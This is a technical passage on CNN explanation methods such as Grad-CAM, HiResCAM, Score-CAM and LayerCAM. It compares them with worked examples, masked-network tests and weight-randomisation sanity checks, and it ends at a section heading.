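Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, responded to criticism of gradients by measuring what happens when a channel disappears. If $S_c^{-k}$ is the score with channel $k$ set to zero, the usual weight is the relative drop,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{-k}}{S_c}.$$

According to Fu and colleagues, the definition divides by the size of the feature map, but the original paper approximates that size with the class score. The method needs a new computation for every channel, and Fu and colleagues timed it at 0.735 seconds per image, compared with 0.021 for Grad-CAM.

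On a pooled linear head, removing a channel lowers the score by its weight times its mean, $w_k^c \mu_k$. The relative drop therefore already includes the channel's mean activation, and the map multiplies it by the activation again. The example doesn't show this effect because both channels have a mean of 2, so the extra factor is the same for each.

If we double every value in channel 1 and halve every class's weight on it, every product of weight and activation stays the same, and so do all the scores and class activation maps. In a plain convolutional network, we can double the channel exactly by doubling the weights and bias of its filter in the last convolutional layer, because a ReLU preserves positive factors. The relative drop also stays the same, but it now multiplies a feature map twice as large.

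The table applies this to the rival class $d$, which has weights 1 and 2, no bias, and relative drops of 1/3 and 2/3. Each map is written with its top row first, then its bottom row.

| Channel 1 multiplied by | Weight of $d$ on channel 1 | Score of $d$ | Class activation map | Ablation-CAM, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4, 6 / 8, 6 | 1.33, 2 / 2.67, 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 4, 6 / 8, 6 | 2.67, 2.67 / 2.67, 2.67 |
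| 4 | 1/4 | 6 | 4, 6 / 8, 6 | 5.33, 4 / 2.67, 4 |

Doubling the channel makes the Ablation-CAM map flat. Multiplying it by 4 makes the top-left cell the brightest, although it contributed least. All three networks compute the same class scores for every image. This is therefore a worse failure of implementation invariance than the one that affects class activation maps, where equivalent versions of a network differ in their scores.

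Fu and colleagues instead divide the drop by the channel's total activation, which fixes the problem. On a pooled linear head, the weight becomes $w_k^c \mu_k / (N \mu_k) = w_k^c/N$, the same as Grad-CAM's. On a flattened linear head, the map is the same as XGrad-CAM's. The relative drops would be 2 and −1.2, and the map would total 6.4 instead of 4.

The corrected version satisfies the sensitivity requirement by construction on any head. In VGG-16, its totals still differed from the score by 14.5% on average, because the drops in score from removing channels one at a time do not necessarily sum to it when ReLUs follow.

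### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also avoid gradients, but they alter the photograph rather than the grid. They enlarge a feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible. The network then processes this masked image, and the rise in the class score over a baseline image, $r_k$, measures the channel's importance. Their algorithm passes these rises through a softmax across the channels:

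$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The Score-CAM paper raises the concern that Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. In one photograph of a dog, the channel over the head had the largest Grad-CAM weight of three, 0.035, but keeping only its region raised the score least. This alone doesn't show that the weight is wrong, because a masked image still activates all the other channels. The test therefore measures how much the region contributes to the score. The weight describes the channel's contribution, which is known exactly when the network has a pooled linear head.

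Score-CAM's weights depend on the layers before the grid, so a worked example needs a complete network. Let the image have 2 × 2 pixels with a red and a green value each, and let the two channels simply copy those values. With a black baseline and the pooled linear head, channel 1's mask raises the score of $c$ by 4 and channel 2's mask raises it by 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the map is

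$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.93 & 2 \\ 0.07 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom left lowered the score, but its value in the map is slightly positive. The map's values add up to 8 rather than 4. Because softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, no channel can count against the class, and the map's total is always a weighted average of the channels' totals. Leaving out the softmax wouldn't restore the class activation map here, since the weights would be 4 and 0. Wang and colleagues kept the softmax partly because, without it, the map for "cat" highlighted both animals in a photograph of a dog and a cat.

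With the flattened head, each mask raises the score by 2, so both weights are 1/2 and the map is 2 everywhere, even though the top right position accounts for the entire contribution. Score-CAM also fails the rescaling test. Doubling channel 1 changes neither its mask nor its weight, but the map goes from 2 everywhere to 4 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row.

### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

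Grad-CAM++, from 2018, aims to cover more of an object, and to find several objects of the same class. Fu and colleagues write its weights as

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_i a_k^c(i)\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_k(i)} \right),$$

where the coefficients $a_k^c(i)$ come from second and third derivatives. For a head made of linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivative of the class score is zero wherever it exists, which would make the coefficients 0/0. The usual version therefore takes $Y_c = e^{S_c}$. If $g_k(i)$ is the gradient of the ordinary score, the coefficient then simplifies to

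$$a_k^c(i) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k(i) \sum_j A_k(j)}.$$

The exponential also multiplies all the weights by $e^{S_c}$, a common factor that cancels when software rescales the map. The maps below omit it.

With a pooled linear head, the ReLU discards every channel with a negative weight. For $c$, this leaves only channel 1, with a weight of 3/8. The map has 1.5 and 0.75 in its top row and 0 and 0.75 in its bottom row, so it no longer shows the evidence against $c$ at the bottom left.

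Grad-CAM++ also changes positive weights. A channel that adds $s$ to the score supplies a total proportional to $s/(2 + s)$, so a channel adding 6 counts one and a half times as much as one adding 2. This probably helps Grad-CAM++ cover more of an object, because weakly contributing parts become brighter, but it also departs from what the network computed. For $d$, whose weights are both positive, the brightest cell is 1.33 times the darkest, while the true ratio is 2.

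On the flattened head, Grad-CAM++ gives 1.37 and 0.68 in the top row and 0 and 0.68 in the bottom row. The total is about 2.7, or 406 with the exponential factor. That factor alone could explain why Fu and colleagues report errors far larger than the score itself for both of their requirements. Discarding channels by sign probably matters more in practice. Fu and colleagues found that people shown maps of images with two kinds of object identified the highlighted class about 31% of the time with Grad-CAM++, compared with about 70% for the other methods they tested.

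Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted fine detail from earlier layers to sharpen the coarse maps of the last one. LayerCAM is HiResCAM without the negative gradients:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} \right) A_k(i).$$

LayerCAM doesn't average gradients over positions, so gradients of opposite sign can't cancel. In the earlier edge-detection example, where the feature map held 0, 3 and 0 and Grad-CAM's map was blank, LayerCAM recovers the 3.

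On the flattened head it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a total of 10. The top right is too high because LayerCAM leaves out the 2 that channel 2 subtracts there. At the bottom right, channel 1 adds 4 and channel 2 takes away 4, and the map displays only the addition. On the pooled head the total is 6 instead of 4. LayerCAM matches the class activation map there only if every active channel has a weight of zero or more.

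Softmax probabilities don't determine which evidence is for a class and which is against it, so it is hard to defend the map as a picture of only the evidence in favour. Adding 2 to both classes' weights on channel 2, as before, changes the weight of $c$ from −1 to +1, so the channel enters its map. Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes this ambiguity for class activation maps, but not here. Before the change, the difference between the maps for $c$ and $d$ is 2 and 0 in the top row and −2 and 0 in the bottom row. Afterwards, it is 2 and −0.5 in the top row and −3 and −0.5 in the bottom row. Only the later values equal the true difference in contributions. Grad-CAM++ has the same weakness.

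### Weights from Shapley values

Shapley values can divide the score among channels as well as positions. Even when the head contains ReLUs and biases, they add up to the score minus the score for an empty grid. The score drops that Ablation-CAM measures by removing one channel at a time may not add up to that difference.

A channel's Shapley value gives a weight that keeps this total only if it is divided by the channel's total activation. On a linear head, each channel adds the same amount in any order, so the result is XGrad-CAM again. Used directly as weights, Shapley values fail the rescaling test in the same way as relative drops. For $d$ they are 2 and 4, in the same proportion as 1/3 and 2/3. Even the divided version can put the evidence in the wrong place, because it spreads each channel's credit according to that channel's own activation pattern.

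Exact Shapley values would require scores for all $2^{512}$ subsets of VGG-16's last channels, so practical methods approximate them. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, list three methods based on Shapley values: LIFT-CAM (2021), Shap-CAM (2022) and Cai's ShapleyCAM (2025). They found few applications of these methods, and suggest that the methods may require too much computation or be too hard to implement. In July 2025 the three papers together had 182 citations, compared with 31,032 for Grad-CAM. ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to Cai's first-order analysis. These derivatives are zero for the class score of a linear head, so adding them can only change the result for deeper heads.

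The same is true of the gradients in *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), which replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms based on integrated gradients. With a linear head, the gradient is the same for every image, so averaging it along a path of images does not change it.

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines existing maps without deriving the combination from axioms. It removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map and mixes it with a Score-CAM map, weighting each by how much the regions it highlights raise the class score. It then compares the mixture with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Where the two agree, the result is close to the larger value, and where they disagree, it moves towards the average. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.72. Even if both maps summed to the class score, the result would generally sum to more.

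The table compares the rules before clipping, ignoring constant factors on the pooled head and the final bias on the flattened one.

| Method | Equals class activation map on a pooled linear head | Correct total on a flattened linear head | Correct value at each position there | Unchanged by rescaling a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| HiResCAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
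| XGrad-CAM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM, relative drop | No | No | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM, drop divided by channel total | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley value divided by channel total | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score-CAM | No | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | No | No | Yes |
| LayerCAM | Only without negative weights | Only without negative weights | Only without negative weights | Yes |

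## Tests on networks that cannot see part of the image

A heatmap from an ordinary classifier is hard to prove wrong. If Grad-CAM highlights the grass beside a sheep, the network may have used the grass. Several research groups have removed this uncertainty by building networks in which part of the image has no path to the output. Changing the pixels in that part cannot change any class score, so any highlight there is an error.

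This avoids having to decide how to share out the credit. Gradients, removal and Shapley values all give zero for a region with no path to the output, although they gave three different answers in the earlier example where the score was the larger of two numbers.

### A VGG-16 without its lower rows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the final pooling step from VGG-16, leaving a 14 × 14 grid of positions. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed every weight for the bottom nine rows at zero, then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. The convolutional layers still process the whole photograph, so the channels are active in the bottom rows as usual, but the class scores depend only on the top five rows.

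The hidden part of the photograph is smaller than the hidden part of the grid, because receptive fields extend downwards. In this network they are 196 pixels wide. A position in the fifth row of the grid is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, so it can depend on pixels as far down as pixel row 170. The bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, therefore have no influence on the scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone.

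The masked network still classified images reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4%. The researchers think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object near the centre.

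The tests used two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image contains two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the dead zone. Each image in the first set joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The second set consists of cropped pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3, each showing one animal stacked on another. These images are hard for methods that weight whole channels, because the lower animal activates many of the same channels as the upper one.

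The measure compares the dead zone with the whole map:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the map after clipping and enlargement, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared values. A map that is blank in the dead zone scores 0. A uniform map scores 49% rather than 24% because the measure takes a square root. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the images in each set, in percent.

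| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Opti-CAM searches for channel weights that give a high class score when the map masks the photograph. EigenCAM shows the strongest pattern shared by the channels, without using the class or the final layers.

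At Grad-CAM's average score of 22.7%, a map's typical values in the dead zone are about two-fifths as high as elsewhere, which is well below uniform but far from blank. EigenCAM scored slightly above the uniform map, but it had little chance of doing well because it ignores the layer that contains the mask. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the network's actual responses instead of gradients, and they did about as badly as Grad-CAM, so noisy gradients can't be the main cause of the poor scores. The differences among these three methods are small compared with the variation between images.

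### Channel-wide weights and the opposite error

All seven methods that failed multiply each feature map by a single number. Suppose one channel holds 4 at a visible position and 12 at a hidden one. The head multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by 0, so the score is 4. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a weight of 0.5, so its map shows 2 and 6. XGrad-CAM's weight is 0.25, which gives 1 and 3. These add up to the correct score, but three-quarters of it is assigned to the hidden position, which contributed nothing. Any positive weight for the whole channel would make the hidden position three times as bright as the visible one.

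HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and gets 4 and 0. Its perfect score of 0 in the table follows from this formula. The gradient is zero wherever the mask has removed the weights, so HiResCAM would have scored 0 on any images, even before the network was trained.

But HiResCAM makes the opposite error. Its enlarged map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although the network ignores only 24%. The network can use the pixels between rows 89 and 170 because they lie within the receptive fields of the top five grid rows. If an animal's legs at pixel row 150 raise the score through a position in the fifth grid row, HiResCAM displays that contribution around pixel row 72. The lower grid positions did contribute nothing, but the enlarged map wrongly suggests the same of all the pixels beneath them.

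The measure counts only highlights in the dead zone, so it doesn't penalise this error. A map with a single, arbitrarily placed bright pixel near the top would also score 0.

### The theorem for untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can highlight a hidden region in a simpler network with random weights. The network applies $K$ filters to a greyscale image, then a ReLU, max pooling and a linear head, without a bias, on the flattened output. The head's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

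Let $N$ be the number of positions before pooling, where Grad-CAM draws its map, and $N'$ the number after pooling. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected value of the clipped map at position $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L(i)] \ge \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}} \sqrt{\frac{N'}{16\pi}}\, \frac{\tau^2}{N}\, \lVert m_i \rVert_2,$$

where $m_i$ is the patch of the image under the filters. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and the formula is the same in the visible and hidden halves.

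The proof relies on clipping, which sets the map's negative values to zero. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the sum of the head's weights for that channel, divided by $N$, so it is a random number with mean 0, independent of the filters. The unclipped map at position $i$ is the sum of the activations there, each multiplied by one of these random weights, so it is as likely to be positive as negative and averages 0. Clipping makes the average positive, and its size depends on how active the channels are at that position, regardless of whether the head uses it.

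The threshold of 20 filters comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound that the researchers use in the last step. The expected value is positive even with one filter, but a positive expected value is a fairly weak result because the clipped map is still zero at any given position in at least half of these random networks.

The theorem doesn't cover trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that networks stay close to their initial weights under some conditions, but their trained VGG-16 is more direct evidence. They also defend the single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet. However, the theorem applies to linear heads on flattened feature maps. ResNet averages over positions before its linear layer, so a weight can't be zero in one half of the grid and non-zero in the other.

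### Grids of disconnected photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, had already tested maps on networks with disconnected inputs. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own copy of the classification head, which receives only that photograph's features. The methods draw a map over all four sets of features for one head's class score. The parts of the map covering the other three photographs should be blank, because those photographs cannot affect that score. They call this setting DiFull, for "fully disconnected".

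They put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. A method that finds features typical of the class, whether or not the head used them, will highlight both. The test score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the correct photograph. A uniform map would score 25%, and a map that highlighted only these two photographs, equally, would score 50%.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for each of two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM tended to highlight both copies. LayerCAM highlighted only the correct copy, and so did multiplying each activation by its gradient, which is HiResCAM without the clipping.

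Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-18 even though that network normally has a pooled linear head. In DiFull, each head averages over only its own quarter of the grid. The gradient is constant within that quarter and zero in the other three, but Grad-CAM averages it over all four and applies that average at every position. Drawing the map on only the quarter that the head uses would restore the exact sum.

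For comparison, Rao and colleagues also tested an ordinary head, which averages over the whole grid of four photographs, each of a different class. Grad-CAM then located the right photograph well at the last layer, and activation times gradient did about equally well. For ResNet-18 the two methods must agree, because they are the same calculation when the head is pooled and linear. The correct map is also uncertain in this version of the test. In one grid with two species of dog, each dog's features affected the score for the other, so a map that highlighted both could have been correct.

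A third version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers across the whole grid, so receptive fields can cross the borders between photographs. Its results were very similar to DiFull's, so Grad-CAM's failure doesn't depend on processing the photographs separately.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests to larger networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and found the same failure. They explain that a covered patch can still affect the network through its shape and location, as happened in the occlusion experiments with black squares, so they removed the patch's connection to the head instead, which prevents it from having any effect.

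Methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to channel-wide weights. RISE masks the image at random thousands of times and credits each pixel according to the class score when that pixel is visible. It often highlighted disconnected photographs because their pixels happened to be visible alongside pixels that mattered.

### Designed images and hand-set weights

Designing the images is easier than redesigning the network, but it gives a less certain answer. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six classes of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes used the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The trained networks were about 99% accurate on new images. The researchers then took the shape's pixels as the correct explanation and used them to compare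 ways of scoring heatmaps.

High accuracy makes it likely that the networks relied on the shapes, but it doesn't show that they used every part of them. A network could recognise a square from its corners alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *AttributionLab*. They designed images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on the training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. A faithful map for that network would look wrong to anyone who assumed it used all the relevant objects.

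They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its score for each class is the number of pixels of a certain colour. Every pixel of that colour contributes equally to the score, so the correct map is known for the visible parts of the image as well as the irrelevant ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a set of such hand-built models with matching datasets. It defines the correct attributions relative to a baseline input, so even when a network is fully understood, a convention is still needed for what counts as the absence of a feature.

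### Regions that change the scores but not the prediction

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, built networks in which half of the image affects the raw outputs but not the final prediction. The networks predict a direction. Their last layer outputs a vector, and a fixed final step divides it by its length. One half of the image determines the vector's direction, while the other half passes through a separate branch and affects only the length, which the division removes.

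When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to the raw coordinates, it placed half of its total on the irrelevant half of the image for directions in a plane, and 72% for directions in space. HiResCAM did no better in the plane. The irrelevant half did affect the raw coordinates, so the channel-wide weights were not the cause. When the researchers measured only changes in direction, at least 99.9% of each map fell on the relevant half.

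Bin Zaqy and Bent compare this to softmax, whose output stays the same when every class score changes by the same amount. A region that raises all the scores equally therefore appears in every class's activation map, but not in the difference map between two classes. The dead zone in the masked VGG-16 affects neither the scores nor the probabilities, so this distinction doesn't matter there.

### How far the results apply to ordinary networks

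One network is enough to disprove the claim that Grad-CAM highlights only what a network used. Passing such a test proves much less, as the *AttributionLab* paper emphasises, because the method may still fail on other networks. Rao and colleagues add that their grids don't test whether a map is correct within the permitted photograph. Similarly, the masked VGG-16 doesn't test whether a map is correct above the dead zone.

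The errors would probably differ in size on ordinary photographs and networks. In the masked VGG-16, the weights drop to exactly zero at a fixed row, and the test images place a second animal of the same class just below the visible area. Grad-CAM can also misplace evidence in an ordinary VGG-16, but these tests don't show by how much. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is an artificial setting.

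Bin Zaqy and Bent found that separate branches can make an error look larger than in a network that shares features. In 35 networks, they mixed varying amounts of information from the relevant half of the image into the branch that sets the length. For maps based on plain gradients, the share of the map wrongly placed on the irrelevant half fell from 63% with no mixing to about 40% with the most. The irrelevant half still had no effect on the predicted direction in any of these networks. Grad-CAM's error on the masked VGG-16 has a different cause, so a similar reduction there is only a possibility.

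The error can't occur in this form at the last layer of a network with a pooled linear head, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Bin Zaqy and Bent checked this agreement on networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. They deleted the pixels that each method highlighted and measured how far the predicted time moved. For three convolutional networks with global average pooling, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.002 hours. For a vision transformer that predicts from a class token, they differed by 0.36 hours with the raw outputs and 0.73 hours with the direction.

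## Randomisation tests: whether maps change when the network's weights or labels are scrambled

Randomisation tests destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heatmaps change. If a map looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it can't show what the network learned in training. These tests work on any trained classifier, whereas testing a map on a network that ignores part of the image requires building such a network first.

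### Two ways to undo the training

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests. The weight test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers started with the layer that computes the class scores and worked down towards the pixels. They left each layer scrambled as they moved to the next, and drew a new map after each step. In the independent version, they scrambled one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

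The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a second network trained on the same images with their labels shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. A large enough network can memorise shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each shuffled-label network until it matched the labels of more than 95% of the training images, although it did no better than guessing on new images.

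The weight test mainly used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet that also ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. On this network, Grad-CAM at the last layer matches the class activation map apart from scale and clipping. The test scrambled Inception v3 in 17 stages. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks. The convolutional one has a hidden layer of 1,024 units before its class scores, so the exact sum doesn't hold for it.

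The researchers measured how similar two maps were in four ways. Spearman's rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by value and correlates the two rankings. They computed it with the original values and again with absolute values, which treat strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern in small windows. The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions in which brightness changes across each map. Identical maps score 1 on all four. When the researchers compared gradient maps with random noise on 50 ImageNet photographs, the average score on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

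### Which maps changed

The simplest map in the comparison, the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, changed when the weights or labels were randomised. Grad-CAM's maps also changed in both cases, and they became more disconnected when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass the tests.

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test because its maps hardly changed even when the weights in every layer were random. The method computes a gradient for each pixel but sets negative gradients to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. In one example, which used a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a completely random one.

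Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed, so a method can fail the test even if it is built on one that passes. The fine detail in the product comes from the Guided Backpropagation map, which doesn't change under randomisation.

Grad-CAM's own pass depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods. The formula for SSIM suggests why. The score for a window is a brightness factor multiplied by a pattern factor. If the window's average values in the two maps are $m$ and $n$, its variances are $s$ and $t$, and the covariance is $q$, then

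$$\text{brightness} = \frac{2mn + a}{m^2 + n^2 + a}, \qquad \text{pattern} = \frac{2q + b}{s + t + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small constants. Inception v3's last grid has 8 × 8 positions, so an enlarged Grad-CAM map is very smooth, and a window five pixels wide is often almost flat. In a flat window the variances and the covariance are close to zero, so the pattern factor is close to 1. If the window is also blank in both maps, the whole score is 1. If one map has a value of 0.8 there and the other 0.4, the score is still about 0.8. Two smooth maps can therefore score well without highlighting the same things.

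The comparison with random noise doesn't reveal this problem, because noise varies from pixel to pixel, while Grad-CAM maps are smooth. A fairer baseline would be the SSIM between the Grad-CAM maps of two unrelated photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors, simple image filters that highlight sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained network, yet its output can look like a convincing explanation because objects have edges. To explain why gradient maps show edges, they analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges even if the filter is random.

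This small network has one channel and a pooled linear head, so its class activation map is the feature map, up to a constant factor. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The score is then the total strength of the edges where brightness rises from left to right, and a map of those edges explains it exactly. A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the map is wrong.

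### Scrambling a pooled linear head

The first step of the cascade replaces only the final linear weights. With a pooled linear head, one can work out what happens to the class activation map. The feature maps $A_k$ stay the same, and random weights $v_k$ take the place of the trained weights $w_k^c$, which gives the map

$$R(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k A_k(i).$$

If the random weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0, any set of weights is as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed. Reversing the signs turns $R$ into $-R$, which reverses the sign of its correlation with the original map. The expected correlation is therefore exactly zero.

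A single draw can be far from zero. In the earlier example with four positions, the map for class $c$ was

$$M_c = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With random weights, the top-left value is $4v_1$, the bottom-left value is $4v_2$, and both values on the right are halfway between them. If $v_1$ is larger than $v_2$, the new map ranks the positions exactly as the trained one did, so the rank correlation is 1. Otherwise the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. A single scramble of this head would therefore produce a perfect match half the time. A network with 2048 channels leaves more room for variation, but the example shows why it is worth repeating the test with several sets of random weights.

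Clipping changes this, as it did in the theorem for untrained networks. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, the expected value of the clipped map at position $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(R(i))\bigr] = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(i)^2}.$$

When the linear weights are scrambled, the map for any class is brightest, on average, where the channels are most active. The trained map is often bright in the same places, for instance when an object activates many channels and a plain background activates few. The two maps then remain somewhat similar after clipping.

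*FedXCrop* (2026) ran this test on a network that classifies crop diseases, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. Scrambling only the classifier left a rank correlation of 0.39 between the old and new Grad-CAM maps. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the later feature layers were also scrambled, and to 0.18 when the whole network was scrambled. The similarity lost after the first step presumably came from feature maps that scrambling the classifier had left unchanged. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75 after the first step and 0.26 after the last.

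Inactive regions can also inflate the rank correlation. Suppose only the top row of a 2 × 2 grid is active, where channel 1 holds 4 and 2, and channel 2 holds 2 and 4. The trained weights of 3 and −1 give 10 and 2 in that row, while scrambled weights of 1 and 2 give 8 and 10. The brightest cell has moved, but the rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 because both are zero in the bottom row. If those two cells were the only active ones in a 7 × 7 grid, the rank correlation would be 0.999. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values instead of their order, would be 0.76 on that larger grid. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather, uses Pearson's correlation because most values in its maps are close to zero.

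The exact sum holds for random weights too, so a scrambled network's class activation map still adds up to that network's class score. If this map looks like the original network's map, the positions contribute in similar proportions in both networks. The resemblance is therefore not evidence against class activation maps.

A large change doesn't prove that a map is right either. If faulty software always drew the map for class $d$ when the user requested class $c$, scrambling the weights would still change its maps completely, and the software would pass the test. Grad-CAM maps also change with the weights, but they can still highlight the wrong part of an image, as they did for the VGG-16 that could not use the lower part of the image.

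The weight test does detect methods that ignore the final layers. For instance, scrambling only the linear layer leaves an EigenCAM map unchanged. Scrambling the whole network changes the channels and therefore the map, so a comparison made only at the end of the cascade could miss the problem.

### The choice of similarity measure

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) gives an example in which the test's outcome depends on the choice of measure. The network is a small transformer for medical images whose class score is an exact average of evidence from 196 patches, taken at two depths. Its own map passes this evidence through a softmax over the patches, which makes every value positive. Angelakis scrambled all the weights and compared the maps before and after on 28 images. The last column gives the share of the brightest 10% of patches that stayed in the brightest 10%, which would be about 0.10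 by chance.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of brightest patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Grad-CAM and the network's own map hardly changed by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but rank correlation showed no remaining similarity to the original maps. The overlap column ranks the four methods in the opposite order from the cosine column, with integrated gradients changing least instead of most.

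Cosine similarity is high for any two positive maps whose values are fairly even. For example, the maps (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. Rank correlation can instead exaggerate small differences, because it treats a difference of 0.01 like a difference of 10.

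In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found a case where SSIM detected a change that rank correlation missed. Their methods rewrite a ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights. When they scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation for one of these methods, SplitLRP, stayed at about 1.00 and the HOG score at about 0.99, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. They still consider SplitLRP fairly insensitive to the weights, and attribute this to very large gradients in the rewritten network, which mean that changes in the last layers barely affect the map.

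Grad-CAM seemed not to change on Inception v3 when measured by SSIM, and SplitLRP seemed to change on VGG-16 by SSIM but not by the other two measures. Measures can disagree because the rank order of pixels can stay the same while their brightness changes a lot, or, in a smooth map, the order can change while the brightness changes little. A test result therefore means little if the reader doesn't know which measure was used.

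### Noise gets the best score

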